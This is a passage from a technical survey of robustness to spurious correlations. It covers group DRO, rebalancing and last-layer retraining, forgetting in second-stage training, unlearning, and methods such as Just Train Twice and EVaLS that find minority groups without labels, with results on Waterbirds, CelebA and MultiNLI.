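The third and last rows look alike at first because both images contradict the network's shared features, so the network can classify them as labelled only by memorising them. When it trains on balanced data, it soon no longer needs memorised details to classify the genuine minority image, but it needs more of them for the mislabelled one. Forgetting during a balanced second stage might therefore help to tell the two apart, which methods without group labels often fail to do.

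These predictions assume that the second dataset consists of new images. If an experimenter instead balances the original data by removing images, the network keeps training on the rest, and only the removed images are at risk of being forgotten. In Waterbirds, the removed images would include 4,443 of the 4,555 majority images.

No published experiment appears to have tracked individual examples through a rebalanced second stage. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) comes closest. To improve accuracy on unusual data, it fine-tuned the language models BERT and XLNet for three epochs on a full training set, then for three more at a smaller learning rate on only the "forgettable" examples, which stood in for the minority. In the formula, a second dataset without majority examples has P = 0, so majority examples from the first stage lose margin whenever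 the background is the stronger feature. The smaller learning rate may have limited these losses.

### Learning rate and new classes

Forgetting time depends on both the example and the training settings. With a very small learning rate, a large network can fit the second half while forgetting almost nothing from the first, so forgetting times no longer separate mislabelled examples from the rest. If the learning rate is very large, training can become unstable and the network may forget nearly everything. Maini and colleagues found that learning rates similar to the first stage's worked well, although on CIFAR-100 they lowered the rate tenfold for the second stage.

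At suitable learning rates, forgetting times are fairly stable. They correlated at 0.81 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Between network architectures, the correlation was 0.63 overall and 0.85 for the examples forgotten earliest. Because the measure depends on a suitable learning rate, a low count of forgotten examples is hard to interpret without knowing the rate.

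The order of forgetting changes when the second stage introduces new classes. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained ten networks on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 and then on the other half. The networks forgot the test images they had learned last and remembered those they had learned first. The correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered an image was 0.995, but Hacohen and Tuytelaars calculated it from averages over groups of images, which hides most of the variation between single images.

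In the random-split experiments, by contrast, networks retained complex examples that they had learned slowly, probably because the second half of a random split contains similar examples. A dataset of new classes doesn't contain them, so whether the network remembers an image may depend mostly on how large the image's margin was before the second stage.

Hacohen and Tuytelaars also mixed some old images into the second stage. The more they included, the more of the slowly learned images the networks remembered. For a fixed number of old images, those learned at medium speed worked best, since the networks tended to remember the easiest ones without this help and to forget the hardest ones even with it. Someone who adds old majority images to a balanced dataset might follow the same rule, although it has been tested only with new classes.

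### Deliberate unlearning

Machine unlearning removes chosen data or a chosen class from a trained model, for instance after a person asks for their data to be deleted. The result is usually judged against a model retrained without that data. In a rebalanced second stage, forgetting is a side effect, and nobody chooses which examples are forgotten.

Spurious features also complicate unlearning. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make networks trained on biased data forget one class by raising the loss on it. The loss at first rose much more for minority images than for majority ones, but then fell for the minority images, and the network became more accurate on them than before unlearning. A probe also became much worse at predicting the spurious feature from the representation. The method had removed part of the shortcut instead of the class.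 On a version of Waterbirds in which 99.5% of the target class had the matching background, the network still recognised 35% of that class after unlearning.

Removing one group from a classifier can also lower its accuracy on another. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of CLIP to sort CelebA portraits into young women, young men, old women and old men by comparing each portrait with a text description. One method deleted the description of young women and blended part of it into the other three. Accuracy on young men fell by 14 to 26 percentage points, while accuracy on old women rose by 60 to 70. Deleting the description alone changed accuracy on young men by less than one point, so the blending caused the drop. Neither method trained the network further, so the mechanism differs from forgetting in a second stage.

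## Training for the worst group when groups are labelled

Rebalancing usually sets each group's weight by its size alone, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights during training according to each group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues developed the standard algorithm in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Researchers usually run it from the start of training, so only a few studies show how it works as a second stage.

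### The objective and one update

Instead of the overall average loss, group DRO minimises the highest of the group averages,

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. This is the same as minimising the weighted sum Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) against an opponent who chooses the weights q_g, which are never negative and add up to 1. The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually:

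1. Start with equal weights.
2. Compute each group's average loss on a batch of examples.
3. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

Suppose four groups have weights of 0.25 and losses of 0.1, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.2, and η is 1. The multipliers are 1.11, 1.82, 3.32 and 1.22, and the new weights are about 0.15, 0.24, 0.44 and 0.16. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the third group's weight to 0.65. With η = 0.1, a more typical value, the first update would raise it only to 0.27.

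The multipliers accumulate, so a group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses. A group that was hard to learn keeps a high weight until the other groups' total losses catch up. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

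With convex losses, some set of fixed weights would give the same solution as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. With non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. Suppose a network has three possible settings, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). For any fixed weights that sum to 1, the first or last setting has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighting never selects the middle setting, whose weighted loss is always 0.6. Group DRO selects the middle setting because its worst-group loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the other two.

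### Results with and without regularisation

Once a network fits every training example, the highest group loss and the average loss are both close to zero, so the network is nearly optimal for group DRO and ERM alike. The multipliers are all close to 1, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients vanish. This happens even if the network has only memorised the minority examples.

To test this, Sagawa and colleagues used both methods to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and a pretrained BERT on MultiNLI. Standard training used little or no L2 penalty and lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. In a second set of runs, they raised the penalty by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA. In a third, they kept the standard penalty but stopped after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

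| Training | Dataset | Worst training group: ERM | Group DRO | Worst test group: ERM | Group DRO | Test average: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 100% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
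| | CelebA | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement once networks fit their training data, but on Waterbirds it scored 17 points higher than ERM. The group weights may have influenced what the network learned early in training, and 300 epochs may have been too few for that influence to fade.

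A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM gives up accuracy on the minority, and on Waterbirds the strong penalty lowered its worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO keeps the worst group's training accuracy high, and much of that accuracy carries over to new examples because the network cannot memorise the group. The strong penalty did not help BERT, which improved only with early stopping.

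The runs with a strong penalty also used a lower learning rate, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference from standard training. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, because both used the same rate.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and test data than large ones. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term for group size and minimised the highest value of

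L_g(θ) + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse one until its training loss is at least 0.23 lower.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the drop varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and the average barely changed. At C = 4, the adjustment overcompensated on Waterbirds, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

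The groups do not have to match the spurious feature exactly. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues formed 64 groups by replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four attributes that were not spurious, such as glasses. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the original groups and 37.8% with ERM.

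*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for a related problem, in which a classifier must satisfy a fairness constraint in every group. If errors in the group labels leave the group sizes unchanged, a classifier that meets the constraint on the recorded groups can violate it on a true group by at most the share of that group that is mislabelled. For example, if 10% of a group is mislabelled, its rate could exceed the limit by at most 10 percentage points.

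### The objection that weights do not change the final solution

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) argues that group DRO has the same weakness as fixed example weights. Its theory covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step.

The argument starts with a linear model and squared loss. As in the argument about bias transfer, training can only add multiples of the training inputs to the model's weights, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), only one such sum of multiples fits all the examples. Every method that brings the training loss to zero from the same starting point must therefore end at the same model.

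A case with three examples illustrates this. Each has the label +1, and its input lists a core value, a spurious value and three noise values:

- majority: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- majority: (1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
- minority: (1, −1, 0, 0, 1)

If the model starts at zero, the only solution is the sum of 1/5 of each majority input and 1/3 of the minority input. The core weight is 2/5 + 1/3 = 0.73 and the spurious weight is 2/5 − 1/3 = 0.07. Group DRO may take a different path from ERM, but it reaches the same solution. Removing one majority example, however, changes the solution to the sum of 1/3 of each remaining input, and the spurious weight becomes zero.

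An L2 penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² makes the final solution depend on the example weights. With μ = 0.01, counting the two groups equally instead of counting all examples equally lowers the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight only from 0.093 to 0.090. With μ = 1, it lowers the ratio from 0.20 to 0.05, but the model no longer fits its training data, since its scores are between 0.50 and 0.63 instead of 1.

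Zhai and colleagues proved a general version for very wide networks. With squared loss, if a penalised network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions are within a multiple of √ε of those from ERM without a penalty. They conclude that the penalty must substantially worsen training performance to make a difference. The worse performance may not show up in accuracy. With the strong penalty, group DRO still classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly, but its loss can remain well above zero because the penalty keeps margins small.

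The theory describes what happens after unlimited training, so it does not contradict the gains from early stopping. However, Zhai and colleagues note that even with early stopping, such methods have often failed to beat ERM in real applications. The theory also assumes that every example's weight settles at a positive value, and for the logistic loss without a penalty, it covers only linear models.

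The linear result also applies to last-layer retraining when φ(x) has more entries than there are retraining examples. The final layer then depends on the second dataset and the layer's starting weights, but not on how the examples are weighted. This is a reason to change which examples are in the second dataset rather than run group DRO on an imbalanced one. With tens of thousands of retraining examples, as is possible on CelebA, the last layer cannot fit them all, so the example weights still affect the result.

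### Simple balancing as an alternative

If the choice of examples matters most, simple balancing might be enough. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups, which were sampling them equally, so that minority examples repeat, and removing examples from the larger groups. For each method, they ran 50 random combinations of settings five times each. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last two columns show how much the average over the four datasets fell when they allowed only weak regularisation, and when they selected models by average validation accuracy.

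| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Drop: weak regularisation | Drop: selection by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| Removing examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 10.3 | 14.9 |

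Group DRO had the best average across the four datasets, 80.5% against 78.8% for removal, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, removal averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Removal was also much less sensitive to regularisation, as the theory would suggest. It took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39.

ERM did far better here than in most other studies, where it scored between 40% and 50% on CelebA. Careful tuning on validation data with group labels probably explains much of the difference. Idrissi and colleagues therefore conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

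With early stopping, equal sampling resembles removing data. After as many draws as CelebA has training images, the network has trained on each image of a blond man about 29 times on average, but on only about 44% of the images of people who are not blond.

On MultiNLI, both balancing methods trailed group DRO by more than eight points. In earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, equal sampling scored 64.8% on this dataset, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing overcorrects for a mild correlation. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a network must learn other features anyway. Removing examples until the groups were equal in size would leave just 4.4% of the data.

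Differences in difficulty between groups may also matter. Contradictions with a negation are rare but easy, since the negation points to the correct label. Equal sampling gives them a sixth of the training steps, while group DRO gives them little weight once their loss is low.

### Group DRO after an ordinary first stage

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, tested group DRO as a second stage. They trained a network by ERM on 70% of the training data, then applied group DRO to the other 30%, using group labels. The table compares worst-group accuracies. Group DRO from the start had group labels for all the training data, and its figures on the first three datasets are the early-stopping results of Sagawa and colleagues.

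| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM only | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO from the start | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| ERM, then group DRO on the whole network | 79.8% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.1% |
| ERM, then group DRO on the last layer | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |
| ERM, then reweighting on the last layer | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
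| ERM, then removal and last-layer retraining | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Training the whole network with group DRO worked less well as a second stage than from the start, by 10 points on CelebA. But the second stage used only 30% of the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from a biased network. Restricting group DRO to the last layer removed the disadvantage on every dataset except CivilComments and made the method less sensitive to the strength of the L2 penalty. With the size adjustment and more tuning, group DRO from the start reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds, so its deficit there may be due to tuning rather than to when it was applied.

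The second stage needed new examples. When Nguyen and colleagues reused the first-stage data to retrain the last layer, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA.

Group DRO also beat the two balancing methods in the second stage, but balancing by removal left very little data. The Waterbirds split contained 18 waterbirds on land, so equal groups would have had 72 images in total. Deep Feature Reweighting also balances by removal, but it used more images and reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 74.7% on MultiNLI. These results suggest that group DRO has a small advantage on MultiNLI and none on Waterbirds. The comparison leaves out full fine-tuning on balanced data without group DRO, so it cannot show whether group DRO helps or harms when all the weights are trained.

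Training with group DRO from the start does not seem to produce better features than ERM. Nguyen and colleagues varied the first stage of training on Waterbirds, then retrained the last layer in the same way each time. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% after ERM and 88.6% after group DRO. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports similar accuracies of 91.1% after ERM and 90% after group DRO, and concludes that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features. This explains why a brief second stage can match group DRO. Hill and colleagues found a similar match for plain balanced data.

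Group DRO and last-layer retraining both perform poorly when minority examples are very scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied them to networks that were already biased, using small datasets with strong correlations. Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better. The most consistent one creates new minority examples for the training data by changing only the spurious feature in existing images. The validation sets also contained few minority examples, which made tuning unreliable, a particular problem for group DRO because it depends on the right penalty or stopping point.

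Group DRO can also follow a period of balanced training. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs of fine-tuning, then lets group DRO adjust them. The paper's reason is that group DRO is sensitive to the random starting weights and to noisy minority examples early in training.

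### Which first-stage predictions change

Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many predictions on the first-stage images changed after they retrained the last layer with group DRO. They report totals for each group rather than changes for individual images, but the totals show which groups had losses and gains.

| First-stage images | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Predictions changed |
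|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,430 | 100% | 92.6% | 180 |
| Landbird on water | 141 | 100% | 99.3% | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 38 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 747 | 100% | 99.6% | 3 |
| Not blond, woman | 50,311 | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2,609 |
| Not blond, man | 46,652 | 99.6% | 92.2% | 3,489 |
| Blond, woman | 16,012 | 89.9% | 95.2% | 1,000 |
| Blond, man | 964 | 46.3% | 91.8% | 439 |

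On Waterbirds, 183 of the 184 lost images came from the two majority groups. This fits the prediction that balanced training may make the network misclassify majority images it had got right only because of the background. But that prediction does not explain why nearly all the lost images were landbirds. Equalising the groups also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, which probably moved the decision boundary towards the landbirds.

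After the first stage on CelebA, the network still misclassified some of its training images, so the second stage could correct those errors. Nearly all of the 439 changed predictions for blond men went from wrong to right. But the network also began to misclassify about 6,000 images of people who are not blond. After retraining, the worst group was almost always a majority group, on both training images and new ones.

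### Preparing language models for later fine-tuning

Developers can also use group DRO in the first stage of training, to limit how much a later stage undoes. They train language models on examples of safe responses to harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can weaken this training, even if the new data is harmless. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that models lost the safe response on some examples much more readily than on others, and that they lost it on largely the same examples across fine-tuning tasks.

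One method uses a trial run of fine-tuning to divide the safety examples into a vulnerable group and a more stable one. It then repeats the safety training with a form of group DRO that samples more often from the group with the higher loss. The training loss also includes a term for how much small changes to the model's weights would harm each group, since later fine-tuning will change those weights.

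With Chen and colleagues' method, the average share of harmful responses across four later fine-tuning tasks was 24.8%, compared with 34.5% after standard safety training. Accuracy on the new tasks was no worse. On the task where they tested grouping separately, the share was 32.9% with standard training, 26.4% with their method but no groups, and 20.0% with the full method, so grouping accounted for about half of the improvement. The adaptive weights also contributed, since sampling the two groups at fixed rates, in inverse proportion to their frequency, gave 28.6%. Swapping 10% of the examples between the groups raised the share only to 21.1%.

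The method reduces the erosion but does not prevent it, and it requires a trial run to form the groups. These scores are averages over new requests, so they do not directly show whether the model forgot the two groups of training examples more evenly.

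## Finding and protecting minority groups without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and these labels are often missing. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, and a developer who has not noticed a spurious feature cannot label it. Several methods therefore look for minority examples among those with a high loss. The main difficulty is distinguishing minority examples from mislabelled ones, which also have a high loss.

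### How a group can shrink

A speech recogniser may work poorly for people with a minority accent. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when such a service keeps retraining on data from its own users. Some of the poorly served users leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and the retrained model works even worse for those who stay.

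Let n_k(t) be the expected number of users from group k in round t, and R_k(θ_t) their average loss under the current model. Then

n_k(t+1) = n_k(t) · ν(R_k(θ_t)) + b_k.

Here b_k is the number of new users per round, and ν is the fraction of existing users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The group's share of the next training set, α_k, is n_k divided by the total number of users. Hashimoto and colleagues call ν the retention rate, which is unrelated to how much a network retains of what it has learned.

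Even two groups of equal size can become very unequal. Suppose everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has +1, and the service predicts a single number for everyone, with squared loss. ERM predicts 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. If the fraction of a group's users who stay each round is ν(R) = e^(−R), where R is the group's loss, a small difference in group size grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, per round. Of this factor, 1/e comes from the users who stay. The other 2/e comes from the prediction moving towards the larger group, which makes its members more likely to stay. Eventually the prediction almost equals the larger group's value. Hardly anyone in that group then leaves, while 98% of the other group's users leave in every round. New members keep arriving, so the smaller group never disappears, but its share of the data tends to zero.

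### A bound for every group above a minimum size

Hashimoto and colleagues replace the average loss with the highest average loss over all distributions Q that are close to the data distribution P:

R_dro(θ; r) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ)] over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r, where D(Q‖P) = E_P[(q/p − 1)²].

The ratio q/p is the weight that Q gives an example relative to P, and D is the chi-square divergence. Group DRO also minimises a worst-case loss, but only over the labelled groups.

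With r = (1/α_min − 1)², the robust loss is guaranteed to be at least as high as the average loss of every group whose share is α_min or more. Minimising it therefore limits the loss of all such groups without anyone needing to know who belongs to them. For a minimum share of 10%, r is 81.

This radius is larger than necessary. The distribution of a group with share α gives each example at most 1/α times its usual weight. Because this ratio, q/p, averages 1, its square averages at most 1/α, so the divergence is at most 1/α − 1, which is 9 for a 10% group. The drawback of the larger radius is that it also admits any distribution concentrated on just 1/82 of the data, or 1.2%.

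The maximum over all Q looks hard to compute, but it has a simpler dual form,

min over κ of C · √(E_P[(ℓ − κ)₊²]) + κ,

where (ℓ − κ)₊ is ℓ − κ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training ignores every example whose loss is below the threshold κ and weights the others in proportion to ℓ − κ. In practice, one can treat κ as a setting to tune and minimise the average of (ℓ − κ)₊². Hashimoto and colleagues give C = √(1 + 2r), but with their definition of the divergence the exact value is √(1 + r). Their formula is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss, and the guarantee still holds.

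A second result covers repeated retraining. Suppose half of all new users belong to the minority, no group keeps more than 90% of its users per round, and α_min is 20%. A minority that starts above 20% of users then remains above 20% as long as it keeps at least 75% of its users each round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to check in practice.

### A simulation and a user study

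In the simulation, one boundary classified both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance on the other. Each group gained 1,000 users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. With ERM, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the robust objective, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% for a group that made up 1% of the data.

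The user study tested an autocomplete system for tweets. Hashimoto and colleagues used ERM and the robust objective to train simple language models on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. In each of 1,000 tests, a crowd worker retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one system, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues fed the answers into the recursion to simulate how the user base would change.

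For African-American English, the robust objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The study supports the link between training objective and satisfaction, but it did not observe a real group of users shrinking or recovering. The workers also typed in the dialect assigned to them, which may not have been their own.

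### An adversary that looks for regions of error

The robust objective protects any set of examples that is large enough, including sets that have nothing in common except a high loss. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, protect only groups that a second model can recognise from the features x and the label y. This second model, the adversary, outputs a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1, and example i gets the weight

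ωᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ).

The classifier minimises the weighted loss while the adversary adjusts f to maximise it. No weight falls below 1, so every example still counts towards the loss. A simple adversary cannot pick out scattered errors, so it has to find regions where the classifier does badly.

The method assumes that x and y contain information about group membership. To test this, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other data. The table gives the linear model's accuracy, along with the lowest AUC of any group under ERM and under their method.

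| Dataset | Task | Accuracy: race | Accuracy: sex | Lowest AUC: ERM | Lowest AUC: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.867 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | law school admission | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | reoffending | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.674 | 0.658 |

The method helped where race was easy to predict and did not help on COMPAS, which fits the assumption. But this pattern comes from only three datasets. High accuracy also does not prove that the minority is recognisable, because a classifier can score well by always predicting the most common race. Lahoti and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels in COMPAS played a part. They chose all settings by overall AUC and never used group labels, yet the method did better on Adult and LSAC than weighting known groups by the inverse of their size.

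A linear adversary worked best on these small datasets, but it would not suit Waterbirds, where the minority images are those whose background disagrees with the label. That condition is an exclusive-or of background and label, which no linear function can represent. A linear adversary that gave its highest weight to waterbirds on land would have to give its lowest to landbirds on water, the other minority group.

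### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a classifier's mistakes directly:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, so that it cannot memorise everything.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, the error set.
3. Train a second network on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated a fixed number of times.

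The second network does not start from the first network's weights, so the results do not show what a trained network forgets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Averaged over four benchmarks, the method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

Liu and colleagues report how common each group was in the Waterbirds error set, which is enough to estimate its makeup.

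| Group | In the training data | In the error set | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, a majority group. These images help because waterbirds are the smaller class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. But replacing every image in the full set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The method's benefit therefore depends on how many images it repeats from each group, which agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that group balance explains the gains from last-layer retraining.

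The error set also has to stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 epochs from the second network's mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs. A related method, CVaR DRO, recomputes its set at every step because it minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. On Waterbirds, the set kept switching between the worst group and other images, and worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%.

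Just Train Twice does not need group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to choose the length of the first run, the number of repetitions and other settings. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM networks they had tuned with group labels.

### When mistakes do not reveal the minority

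Just Train Twice depends on a point in training when the network relies on the spurious feature and has not yet learned the core one, so its mistakes are the minority examples. Such a point exists when the spurious feature is much simpler than the core feature, as in the parity task of Qiu and colleagues, where the method identified the minority well. In the staircase task, the network learns both features at once, so there may be no such point.

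Qiu and colleagues built two harder datasets to test this. One paired a 10-bit spurious staircase with a 14-bit core staircase, with 60,000 examples and a majority share of 0.9. The other joined pictures of cats or dogs, the core feature, to pictures of trucks or cars, with a majority share of 0.95. They measured detection by the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the detected set and the true minority, divided by the number in at least one of them. The score stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped the first run. After they repeated the examples from the best detected set, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the pictures, no better than before.

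A low Jaccard score alone does not explain this failure. The Waterbirds error set in the table contains about 118 of the 240 minority images and about 140 other images. Its score is only 0.31, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. The other images were mostly from the smaller class, so repeating them helped. On the harder datasets, the classes are equal in size, and repeating extra majority examples only strengthens the spurious correlation.

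The core feature was still recoverable in both networks. Retraining the last layer on truly balanced data raised the core correlation from 0.56 to 0.62 on the staircases and from 0.38 to 0.55 on the pictures. Four methods that had to infer the minority lowered it to 0.28 or less on the staircases and 0.15 or less on the pictures, so in these cases trying to rebalance without knowing the groups was worse than leaving the network alone.

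### Mislabelled examples

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could protect unknown groups and also withstand outliers such as mislabelled examples.

Mislabelled examples can dominate the robust objective. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 88% of the data, 2 on a genuine minority that makes up 10%, and 5 on the 2% with wrong labels. With a radius of 81, the worst distribution in the robust objective consists entirely of mislabelled examples. With a radius of 9, which is enough to protect the minority, mislabelled examples still get about a third of the weight. Just Train Twice reduces the problem somewhat because it repeats every misclassified example the same number of times, however high its loss.

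Outlier-robust versions of DRO discard the small fraction of examples with the highest loss before finding the worst case. In this example, discarding 2% would remove every mislabeled example and leave the minority as the worst case. The fraction is hard to choose because discarding too much also removes the minority.

Discarding also works only if mislabelled examples have a higher loss than minority examples, and the two-number model suggests that this depends on timing. At a majority share of 0.95, a network that has learned only the spurious feature has a loss of 3.0 on both minority examples and mislabelled majority examples, so no rule based on loss can separate them. Once the core margin has reached 1, the loss is 1.4 on minority examples and 3.2 on mislabelled majority ones. Wrong labels are therefore hardest to recognise early in training, when mistakes best reveal the minority.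 If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, only about a third of the early network's mistakes would be minority examples.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the objection by flipping labels in the Adult data. With a minimum group size of 20%, Hashimoto and colleagues' objective performed about as well as adversarial reweighting until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, then got sharply worse. Adversarial reweighting declined less as the noise increased, presumably because randomly flipped labels do not form a region that a linear adversary can find. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, forgetting time in a second stage of training separated mislabelled examples from rare ones. It might help here too, but measuring it requires another round of training.

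Other methods, such as Automatic Feature Reweighting, measure the loss on held-out examples, which the network cannot have memorised. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes another, EVaLS. It takes the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples from each class in half of the validation set, and retrains the last layer on them. The high-loss examples come disproportionately from the minority and the low-loss examples mostly from the majority, so the combined set is closer to balanced. Ghaznavi and colleagues proved that, if both groups' scores are normally distributed and the minority's are more spread out, there are always two tails that together are balanced. If the minority's scores are not more spread out, such tails exist only when the groups' average scores are far enough apart. The two tails may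 differ in size, so taking k examples from each is a simplification.

Held-out data solves the problem of memorisation, but mislabelled examples would still be among the first that EVaLS selects. The low-loss examples it also selects only reduce the mislabelled examples' share of the sample.

To choose k without group labels, EVaLS splits the other half of the validation set into artificial groups so that the relationship between the ERM network's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between groups. It then picks the k that gives the highest accuracy on the worst-performing group. On datasets with strong spurious correlations, the share of minority examples differed between the artificial groups by an average of 28.7 percentage points. In some classes of CivilComments and MultiNLI it differed by less than 2 points, so Ghaznavi and colleagues do not recommend this step there.

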